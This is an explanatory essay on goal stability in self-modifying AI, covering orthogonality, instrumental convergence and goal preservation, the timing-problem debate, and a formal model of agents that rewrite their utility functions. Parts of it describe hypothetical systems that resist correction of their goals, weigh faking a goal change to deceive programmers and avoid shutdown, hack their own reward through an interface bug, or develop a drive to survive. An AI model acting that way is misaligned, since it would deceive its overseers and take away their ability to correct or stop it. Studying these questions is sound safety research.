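# Goal stability in self-modifying AI systems and the risk of early errors

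## What goal stability means, and the two worries about it

An AI system has stable goals if it keeps pursuing the same ends while the way it works changes. Goal stability matters most for systems that can alter their own code, their own training or the systems that will replace them. After many rounds of change, such a system may be far more capable, and it may or may not still have the goals its designers gave it. This possibility is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI developers already use existing models to write much of the code behind new ones.

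People worry about goal stability for two different reasons. Some expect that a sufficiently intelligent system will see its assigned goals as unimportant and drop them. Others expect a capable system to guard its goals well, but worry that an earlier, weaker version will change itself without understanding what the change will do. Neither view has a settled name, so "outgrowing thesis" and "early-error thesis" are working labels.

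### How the question arose

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The problem of goal stability is whether that docility would carry over from one machine to the next.

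Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into a design. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. The seed redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it runs out of hardware or can build its own. He wrote that he was not worried about such a system turning against humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was much more cautious. It advised designers to assume that a benevolent goal would have to survive drastic changes in the system's intelligence and outlook, and that the first version must have no unrecoverable errors.

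The computer scientist Steve Omohundro framed the question in economic terms. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he asked whether systems would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that almost all of them would come to protect their goals from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and combined it with a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, about which goals an intelligent system could have. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy surveyed the literature, sorted the types of self-improving software and analysed the limits that computation places on them.

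### Goals, and what it takes to keep one

In this literature, a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything about that outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers the room towards 73. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong uses a similar test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

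Goal stability is about a system's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Instrumental goals are those it pursues because they help with a final goal, and these can change without making the system's final goals unstable. For example, a system whose final goal is to make paperclips might plan to buy steel, then switch to aluminium if that turns out to be cheaper. Bostrom also restricts his argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

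To reason about final goals exactly, theorists write them as utility functions. A utility function U gives a number to each possible outcome, or to each possible history of the world, and a higher number means a more desirable one. An agent with U then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Let U be the number of paperclips. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. Another yields 1,500 with a probability of 90% and none otherwise, for an expected 1,350, so the agent takes the gamble. Doubling every value of U, or adding 7 to each, would change none of its choices. Two versions of a system can therefore have the same goal even if their values of U differ, but they must rank gambles over outcomes the same way.

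Few real systems contain anything like the utility function U as a separate part. Armstrong points out that neural networks, evolved programs and humans do not. For them, a utility function is at most an outsider's description of what they tend to bring about. This makes goal stability much harder to check, because an engineer who can't compare two versions of U line by line has to infer the goal from behaviour. Two versions of a system may behave alike in every situation tested and still differ in the next one.

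### The forms of self-modification

Self-modification covers any change a system makes to its code, weights, goals or decision procedure, or to the successor that will take over from it. The successor is whatever version exists after the change. The main forms put the goal at risk in different ways:

- The system rewrites its code, for instance to make its planning faster. If the goal is explicit and separate, it can come through untouched. But designers may have encoded the goal implicitly, somewhere in a complicated algorithm, and then a change meant only for speed can alter it.
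- The system changes its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. No particular weight holds the goal, so it is hard to say in advance which adjustments leave the goal alone.
- The system edits an explicit goal, such as a written objective or a reward rule. This is the easiest form to notice, because the goal is the very thing under revision.
- The system builds or trains a replacement. Its own goal stays exactly as it was. The risk lies in the transfer, since the old system has to get its goal into the new one.

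Building a replacement counts as self-modification because a system can change the computations it relies on without editing its own code. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) considers a system whose designers give it a revulsion against changing its own source code. The system could still build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. A definition limited to the system's own code would miss both. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself and move between machines, so for such agents the continuity of the goal may matter more than the survival of any particular program.

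Ordinary learning is a borderline case under the definition. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a rough scale that runs from the human brain, which learns new ways of learning on top of fixed low-level mechanisms, to a brain that could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. In reply, Yudkowsky's *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002) distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an outside process makes the improvements and does not itself get better. For example, human culture has accumulated knowledge for millennia without altering the brain's hardware. In strong self-improvement, the system that improves also does the improving. An early change can matter so much in the strong case because the altered system makes all the later changes.

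Goal preservation means that a system keeps the same final goal as it modifies itself. Goal drift occurs when the goal a system in effect pursues changes without the earlier version choosing the change. A system can also change its goal on purpose, and Bostrom lists circumstances in which that would make sense.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which excludes wisdom and moral insight. The thesis will seem absurd to anyone who takes the word to include good judgement.

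In his narrow sense it is fairly hard to deny. Replacing the count of paperclips with a count of staples in the formula for expected utility makes neither the predictions in P nor the search through possible plans any worse. Armstrong has an argument that works even for systems without a separate utility function. Suppose a superintelligent system only answers questions about the world accurately, and a human-level system with some goal G is connected to it. The human-level system asks what each of its options would lead to and takes the best one for G, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that such a pair is possible has to explain why accurate predictions should stop being available when the system asking for them has the wrong goal.

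Armstrong grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, because there are exceptions. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Other goals refer to intelligence itself. An agent that wants to be much less efficient could start out very intelligent but would not stay that way.

That last exception concerns change over time, which the thesis does not otherwise address. Armstrong explicitly limits his claim to what is possible, arguing that for more or less any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. He does not try to show that an agent can move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another, or stay at the one it has. A bishop can stand on any square of a chessboard, but a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. Similarly, a superintelligent paperclip maker may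 be possible even if every system that starts with the goal of making paperclips would lose it by the time it became superintelligent. Bostrom also notes that a combination can be possible without being easy for engineers to build.

So the orthogonality thesis settles neither worry. It does rule out concluding from a system's great intelligence alone that it could not care about paperclips, so anyone who thinks intelligence would remove that goal has to explain how.

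### Paperclips, twice

Suppose an office-supplies company tells an AI system to make paperclips, and the goal survives every upgrade unchanged. Eventually the system becomes more capable than any human. It understands where its goal came from, finds no reason to keep pursuing it, and either stops or takes up something it judges more worthwhile. The outgrowing thesis describes this kind of case, in which a system abandons its goal without any bug and understands exactly what it is abandoning.

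Some who hold this view, as Yudkowsky once did, expect the system to discover moral truths and act on them. In a December 1998 message, he contrasted an AI full of arbitrary assertions with "a tight chain of pure logic seeking out the correct answers", and he thought it would be immoral to make sure that machines were kind to humans. He later disowned his 1997 belief that a superintelligence would be moral in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Others still hold the general idea. Armstrong calls the argument that intelligent beings would necessarily behave morally "a surprisingly common one", and a 2025 forum post, *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, contains the claim that recursive self-improvement necessarily ends in "Superwisdom".

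To illustrate the early-error thesis, suppose instead that the system is still a mediocre programmer. It identifies paperclips with a slow routine that checks whether a piece of bent wire would hold paper together. It writes a faster routine, tries it on ten thousand old camera images, gets the same answers, and installs it. The new routine responds to the outline of a paperclip, which makes no difference in the present factory. A few upgrades later, a far more capable successor finds that it can stamp paperclip outlines out of foil at a hundredth of the cost, and it does so without limit. The original system would have refused the new routine if it had understood the change. The successor has no reason to reverse the change, because it counts the foil outlines as paperclips and so measures production as better than ever.

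In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro warned that a change that subtly alters a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, throughout its entire future. He concluded that systems would deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, but that helps only if they can deliberate well. An early wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes this condition explicit, saying that a seed AI with a friendly goal stays safe if it is "sufficiently able to make predictions" about what a modification would do to that goal. But the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a sister site, describes a program that begins with minimal intelligence. Those who hold the early-error thesis conclude from these two descriptions that the condition is least likely to hold at the start. Yudkowsky was similarly not sure, in 2001, that any amount of programming or training could give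 a system lasting structures if it was stupid enough to begin with.

Under the outgrowing thesis, the risk to the goal rises as the system becomes more capable, while under the early-error thesis it falls, at least for a goal that has survived so far. People who expect outgrowing often also expect many systems to converge on the same morality, but mistakes don't tend to produce convergence. Armstrong asks why anyone should expect it when accidents and faulty implementation could just as well leave systems with a wide range of goals.

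The remedies differ too. Developers can guard against early errors by testing changes more thoroughly, keeping the means to undo them, or holding back the riskier modifications until the system is competent to judge them. None of this would help against outgrowing, where the system makes no mistake that a test could catch. A goal that the system still endorses after reflection would help, but it is unclear whether anyone knows how to specify one. Both theses can be true of the same system. It could slip by mistake from wire paperclips to foil outlines in its first month, then give up foil outlines on reflection ten years later.

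### A stable goal and a good goal

Goal stability is not desirable in itself, because a system that reliably keeps a badly specified goal is dangerous. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is the size of that register, the best strategy is to ignore chess and increase the number. A perfect method of goal preservation would carry this defect through every upgrade, and each successor would be better at defending the register. Bostrom makes the same point with a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. Its goal would never change, and it would acquire resources without limit, harming humans if that produced more decimals.

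Even careful programmers can give a system the wrong goals. Armstrong observes that they may install exactly the goals they intended and only later realise that these were not the goals they wanted. Drift might then conceivably improve matters, though nothing would steer it in a good direction. Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain, so he wanted an architecture that could recover from it. A system that resisted every change to its final goal would also resist correction of these errors.

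## Why a system would be expected to protect its goals

Designers would not have to program this resistance into a system. Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Protecting the present goal is one of these. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, because filing avoids trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The claim about goal preservation is that a system has a similar reason to keep its final goal, almost whatever that goal is.

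### The argument from the present goal

The argument goes like this:

1. A system that can modify itself predicts what each of its options would lead to, and changing its own goal is one of those options.
2. It ranks the options by the goal it has when it makes the choice.
3. A successor with a different goal would work towards that goal instead, and would usually achieve much less of what the present system is after.
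4. Changing the goal therefore usually ranks below keeping it, so the system rejects the change.

Suppose the paperclip maker could change its goal to making staples. If it keeps its present goal, it expects to make 1,000 paperclips. If it adopts the staple goal, it expects a total of only 10, all made before its successor converts the factory to staples. The successor might then make 5,000 staples and value that result highly. But the current system gives staples no value, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and keeps its goal. Greater intelligence would make its estimates of the two totals more accurate but would give it no reason to value staples.

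The argument rests mainly on the idea that a system would judge any new goal by its current one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, explain this with a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and will probably keep the paperclip goal. A system can reject even an addition to its goal for the same reason. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's position, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being altered to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

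The usual analogy is with Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. He would be happy with the results after taking the pill, but he has to decide using his current values, and he currently abhors killing.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, states two conditions for this reasoning. The system must care only about maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. If the paperclip maker does not realise that a software patch will change its goal from paperclips to staples, it never makes the comparison between 1,000 and 10, so its current goal gives it no reason to resist the patch.

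Usually the system will be unsure what a change would do. Suppose an upgrade would raise output from 1,000 paperclips to 1,100, but has some probability p of leaving the system with the staple goal. The expected output after the upgrade is

1,100 × (1 − p) + 10 × p

and this beats 1,000 only if p is below about 9%. Even at 5%, where the upgrade is worth making, the system would gain from a closer look. A check that reliably exposed a bad upgrade would raise the expected output from about 1,045 to 1,095, so it would be worth delaying production by up to about 50 paperclips to carry it out. This is the sort of reasoning behind Omohundro's expectation that systems would deliberate carefully before they modify themselves.

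The same arithmetic can also justify taking large risks. If the upgrade would raise output tenfold, to 10,000, and the system can neither check it first nor get the same gain more safely, it should accept the upgrade at any p below about 90%. A system that reasons flawlessly about its goal could therefore knowingly take a very large risk of losing it. People relying on that goal to keep the system safe would presumably want much better odds. By this argument, a system has a reason to protect its goal, but the strength of that reason depends on what it stands to gain by taking the risk.

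### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Bostrom treats goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, as one case of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals, such as survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. Bostrom also expects more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons more reliably. If he is right, greater intelligence should make a system better at guarding its goal, which is the opposite of what the outgrowing thesis predicts.

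Humans are an apparent exception, since they often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests that this might often be because they do not know precisely what their values are. A person who can't say what her values are will have trouble noticing a threat to them.

He also lists four situations in which an agent may change its final goal on purpose. Two of them involve other agents. If potential partners can see what an agent wants, it may lose good deals because they expect it to cheat. It could then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. Others may also have preferences about the agent's final goal, and it could change that goal to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Omohundro had already described a hostile version of such a change, which Miller and colleagues quote. An agent might add a term to its utility function that favours revenge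 even when revenge sets back its other goals, then reveal this to an opponent. If the opponent believes it, the agent may never have to take revenge.

Some agents would accept a change to their goals under pressure. Self-Aware Systems gives the example of a very poor system that takes payment to alter its goals to promote a marketer's products. After a military defeat, a system would rather accept a modification that kept some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. In both cases, the system is still choosing the best available outcome by its original goals.

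In another of Bostrom's exceptions, the final goal is partly about the agent's own goals. For example, an agent might want to become motivated by compassion. If it isn't yet, it must change its motivation to achieve its present goal.

The remaining exception arises when storing or processing a goal takes too many resources. Suppose the paperclip maker's utility function includes a long clause on how to count paperclips in zero gravity. Keeping the clause uses computing power that could otherwise produce 5 more paperclips. The clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering, and if it does, having it will produce 200 more. Keeping it therefore gains an expected 0.2 paperclips and loses 5, so the system deletes it. This is harmless if the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is about right. But a prohibition on some disastrous action might also seem almost never to apply, and a system that underestimated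 either the chance of it applying or the stakes could delete it too.

### A paperclip maker that gives up paperclips

Miller and colleagues tell the longest story about a deliberate change of goal. It follows an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that begins below the human level. Its programmers instruct it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has no other goal. It works out that it could make more paperclips if it were more intelligent, and improves itself to roughly the human level. When the programmers discover this, they start to worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. They also expect fame and fortune from owning such a system, so they ask it what could be done about their fears instead of shutting it down at once.

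The system first considers promising to look after the programmers. But it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it realises that everyone else still has reason to fear it, and changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. When the programmers worry that it might be faking, it rewrites the code that determines its goals to make it easier for humans to understand. It also gives itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

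This seems at first to contradict the argument for goal preservation. Miller and colleagues ask why, if some behaviour would produce more paperclips, the system doesn't just behave that way and keep its old goal. They answer that changing its goal is itself one of the system's possible actions, and other agents respond to that change.

Some made-up numbers show how this can work. Suppose the system would make 10,000 paperclips if the programmers left it running, but there is only a 10% chance that they will do so while it cares solely about paperclips. Openly keeping the goal yields an expected 1,000 paperclips. Changing to a half-and-half goal would cut output to 5,000 but raise the chance of being left running to 90%, for an expected 4,500. Pretending to change would preserve the full output, but with a 30% chance of success it yields an expected 3,000. A system that cares only about paperclips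 would therefore choose the real change, unless its chance of successful deception rose above 45%. The system in the story also considers merely pretending to change. It rejects the idea because it thinks the programmers would be too likely to catch it, so a system better at deception would have kept its goal.

According to Miller and colleagues, a system would change its utility function only if it expected the change to serve its old one better. It will usually expect this only if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants. Both conditions hold in their example, where two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates to receive less than $80 will probably get its $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably keep its utility function,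 because it would have nothing to gain from reassuring anyone.

They present these cases as counterexamples to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any given environment. They do not dispute the weak version, which holds that more or less every such combination is possible in some environment. The strong version fails because whether a system keeps its goal can depend on how intelligent it is and on who has power over it. That seems right, but Armstrong's argument about what kinds of agent are possible still holds.

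The story does not support the outgrowing thesis. The system makes the first change because it wants paperclips and has found an indirect way to get more of them, and it never decides that paperclips are unimportant. The pressure to change its goal also comes from other agents' power over it, so it would have less reason to change if it became more powerful than all of them. Miller and colleagues do imagine a very competitive future in which many AGIs converge on almost the same utility function. This resembles the convergence that some believers in the outgrowing thesis expect, but these AGIs converge on whatever helps them survive among their rivals, which need not be true or good.

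Designers who count on a stable goal still have reason to worry, because a system judges each change to its goal by the goal it has at the time. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. Because both expect to gain, each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third system, whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while surrender would bring 500 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half weights, war scores 100 and surrender scores 250, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It chose correctly each time by the goal it had then, but it would have rejected the second change under its original goal.

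The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by using its first change to bar any later changes to its utility function that would be a loss by the standards of its original goal. But Miller and colleagues expect partners to look for hidden ways back to an old goal, and to trust a system less when they suspect one. A thumbtack maximiser, for example, would gain little from an ally that might stop valuing thumbtacks at its next upgrade. To get the full benefit of an alliance, a system may therefore have to give up some control over its future goals.

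### The timing problem

This reasoning assumes that a system judges a change of goal by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Bostrom wants his argument to cover agents with bizarre final goals that they have no good reason to pursue, so he can appeal only to means-rationality.

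On their view, an agent violates means-rationality when it fails to take a means required for a goal it has. Before the paperclip maker adopts the goal of making staples, it has not yet failed to achieve anything. Afterwards it makes hardly any paperclips, but making paperclips is no longer its goal. The "timing problem" is that the agent never seems to fail at a goal while it still has that goal.

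Some philosophers think that instrumental rationality leaves people free to drop their ends. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) defends the view that people must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Suppose you intend to catch an early train and know that you will sleep through it unless you set an alarm. You can satisfy the requirement by setting the alarm or by giving up on the train. You violate it only if you still intend to catch the train but don't intend to set the alarm.

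The obvious reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that an agent has to decide to abandon its goal while it still has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper illustrates this with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and decides not to press the button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she makes that decision, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

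Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, except when the missing means is the goal itself. They reason that Marian's wall can end up unpainted only after she has lost the goal of painting it, so the unpainted wall is not her failure. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the means a goal requires, rather than in failing to achieve the goal, and that keeping the goal is one of those means.

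The critic seems to be right about Marian. If you intend to catch the train and deliberately set no alarm, you make your mistake the night before, even if a barking dog happens to wake you in time. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, argues more generally that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend before they begin to act on it. However, this does not show that every agent must keep its goals. On the view that Way defends, Marian would do nothing wrong if she stopped intending to paint the wall. Coherence alone does not require her to keep wanting a blue wall. Her wish for the wall to be blue does count against stopping, and how much it counts depends on what exactly she wishes for.

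One commenter in the discussion makes this difference precise with two formulas. Let V be the score that an agent's goal gives to the state of the world s at a time t. One kind of agent scores the whole future by the goal it has now:

Σ V_now(s_t)

Another kind scores each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment:

Σ V_t(s_t)

In the earlier example, the paperclip maker would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its goal, or 10 paperclips and then 5,000 staples if it switched. By its present goal, it would score 1,000 for keeping the goal and 10 for switching, so it would keep it. If it instead scored each moment by the goal it held at the time, switching would score 5,010 and it would switch. As the commenter notes, such an agent would want to move straight to whatever goal was easiest to achieve. Formal models of self-modification also depend on whether an agent judges the future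 by its present goal or by the goals it will hold later.

Southan, who took part in the discussion, accepts neither formula. He suggests that an agent could assess the future by its current goal and still treat the failure of that goal as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal. It would then count no failures whether it kept or dropped the paperclip goal, so it would have no reason to prefer either. Such an agent seems possible, but its goal would be something like "make paperclips for as long as I have this goal" rather than "make as many paperclips as possible". Another commenter doubts that an aim without any desire for the result counts as a goal. Telling your boss that you have the goal of finishing a report when you have no desire to finish it would be close to lying.

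The Gandhi analogy obscures this difference. Gandhi presumably thinks that killing is wrong, and Southan grants that an agent with such a belief might have a reason not to turn itself into a killer. But the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on that reason, because it does not assume that anything really is right or wrong. Abandoning a goal may also make a person worse off, while an AI system may have no well-being to lose. Gandhi's refusal of the pill may therefore seem obvious partly for reasons unrelated to means and ends. The comparison between 1,000 and 10 paperclips is a better test, since it requires only a system with the goal that paperclips exist.

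A very short-sighted agent might not protect its goal. A commenter imagines an agent that looks only at the next step and has two actions, each of which makes 10 paperclips. One of them also changes its goal to making cakes. The agent is indifferent between them, so it might lose its goal by chance. Planning one more step ahead usually removes the indifference, but not always. Suppose an agent that plans two steps ahead has the goal of making paperclips and not killing anyone, and no killing within those two steps would get it more paperclips. It could then delete the part about killing without foreseeing any worse outcome. The commenter doubts that such a short-sighted system would be capable enough to modify itself. Southan thinks short-sightedness is irrelevant to his argument, which is about what rationality requires, not what any agent will do.

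Southan also concedes that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, so the timing problem offers very little support for the outgrowing thesis, since it gives a capable system no reason to drop its goal. It does weaken the idea that any rational agent, however alien, must protect its goals merely because it is rational. The argument for goal preservation still holds for a system that maximises a fixed utility function over the long run, but only because that description already specifies which goal will be used to evaluate future outcomes.

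One commenter thinks people will likely build AI systems with self-protecting preferences, because humans roughly have such preferences, current AI systems seem to have them a bit too, and nobody has a good plan for very useful systems without them. Southan finds this plausible but says it needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make, since they hoped to say something about almost any superintelligence.

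### How general the expectation is

A weaker claim needs fewer of these assumptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine which choices instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's intrinsic desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, in line with Bostrom's conjecture. But a bias allows exceptions, including agents that would better satisfy their current desires by changing them.

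*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), a paper on the language model OLMo-3, similarly treats instrumental convergence as conditional. It argues that capability and goal-directedness may make self-preservation and similar behaviour useful under some conditions, and that recent philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but change what the evidence has to show. For goal preservation, this seems to mean that anyone who predicts that a particular system will guard its goal should have evidence that the system has a lasting goal, can recognise a threat to it, and would not gain more by allowing the goal to change.

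InstrumentalEval is a benchmark with six kinds of task that correspond to the classic convergent drives. Another model judges how far each response shows the relevant behaviour, and the score is the share of responses that cross a threshold. A high score would not establish that the tested model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts. For example, a model could write a passionate defence of its own goals because the prompt resembles a science-fiction story.

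Goal preservation is also harder to predict in a system with several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps with one of an agent's final goals need not help with all of them taken together. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to goal preservation. Suppose a system wants paperclips and also wants its owners to be able to correct it. The owners ask to replace its paperclip goal with a staple goal, which would reduce the number of paperclips it expects from 1,000 to 10. If it values accepting the correction more than the 990 lost paperclips, it will not resist the change. It would still have a reason to resist a change that removed its willingness to accept later corrections, unless its owners asked for that change.

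## A mathematical model of an agent that can rewrite itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation into a mathematical model of an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. They proved that this ability is harmless if the agent predicts what each rewrite would do and scores the result by its current utility function. An agent that doesn't do both may discard its goal, even if it is a perfect optimiser.

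### The agent and its world

In the model, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent observes at that step. For a chess program, the action might be "Knight F3" and the percept the new position and a reward. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far.

A policy, written π, gives the agent's next action for every possible history. A belief, written ρ, gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. The utility function u gives the history a score between 0 and 1 at every step.

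The agent wants high scores over its whole future, but the sum of endlessly many scores could be infinite. Later scores therefore count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the scores are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, then

total utility = s₁ + γ × s₂ + γ² × s₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, each step of delay makes a score worth 10% less. A perfect score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest possible total. A score of 0.5 at every step adds up to 5.

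Since the agent can't know its future percepts, it ranks actions by the expected value of this total under its belief. An action's expected value also depends on the actions that follow it. In the standard model this causes no difficulty, because the same policy chooses every action.

### Actions that change the agent

The new step is to give each action two parts. One part acts on the world, as before. The other selects the policy, or the utility function, that the agent will use at the next step:

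action at step t = (move, π_(t+1)) or (move, u_(t+1))

An agent stays as it is by selecting the policy or utility function it already has. If it selects a new utility function, its next version chooses the actions that are best by that function, so its behaviour changes too.

The model covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock, damages its computer and then follows a different policy. The model also covers the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The model's agent can make any change to itself at any step, which is more than real systems can do. This strengthens a proof of safety, because an agent with fewer ways to change itself also has fewer ways to go wrong.

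Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so a chess program that abandons an opening after losing with it five times may have followed a single policy throughout. The model therefore does not cover goals that drift during learning.

### Three ways to value the future

Once an agent can change, its designers have to settle two things that the standard model left fixed: which utility function scores the later steps, and which policy the agent expects to choose the later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

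- A hedonistic agent scores each later step by whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how the changed version of itself will act.

Let h_k be the history up to and including step k. The value that each agent gives to an action at step t is then

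Hedonistic: E_present [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ]

Ignorant: E_present [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

Realistic: E_successors [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

Each sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. The label on E shows whether the agent expects its present policy or its successors' policies to choose the later actions. The two formulas from the discussion of the timing problem differ only in the goal used to score the future. Here it also matters whether the agent realises that a different version of itself will act.

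### A chess player finds a bug

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward, and its designers expect it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent can type a certain command to change its utility function to one that always returns 1.

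Suppose that γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step. The agent can make a normal move in the same step as the rewrite. The rewritten version has no reason to play well, because every move scores 1 by its new utility function, so suppose that it earns only 0.1 a step in actual rewards. The three agents would value their options like this:

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Rewrites it to a constant 1 | Choice |
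|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Declines |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite, for a total of 10. That is the highest possible total, so no other plan can beat the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues prove that the same holds in any environment, even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its later versions will act.

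They suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off, and they leave open which outcome to expect. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a related case that does lead to a drive to survive. Their agent has a "delusion box", which lets it replace its own observations and so give itself full reward, but the environment can alter its code. In a special case, the only other code it could end up with is a dumb program that always gets zero reward. The agent then gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it does best by acting like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

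The ignorant agent gives both options a value of 5 because it assumes it will keep choosing the same good moves either way. It has no reason to rewrite itself, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident. If it does rewrite itself, the real result is 1.4. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents are typically ignorant in this way if their designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

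The realistic agent expects 0.5 from its normal move and then 0.1 per step from a careless successor. After discounting, the later rewards add only 0.9, for a total of 1.4, so the agent declines the modification.

All three agents optimise perfectly and differ only in how they value the future, so making the hedonistic agent more intelligent would only help it find the bug sooner.

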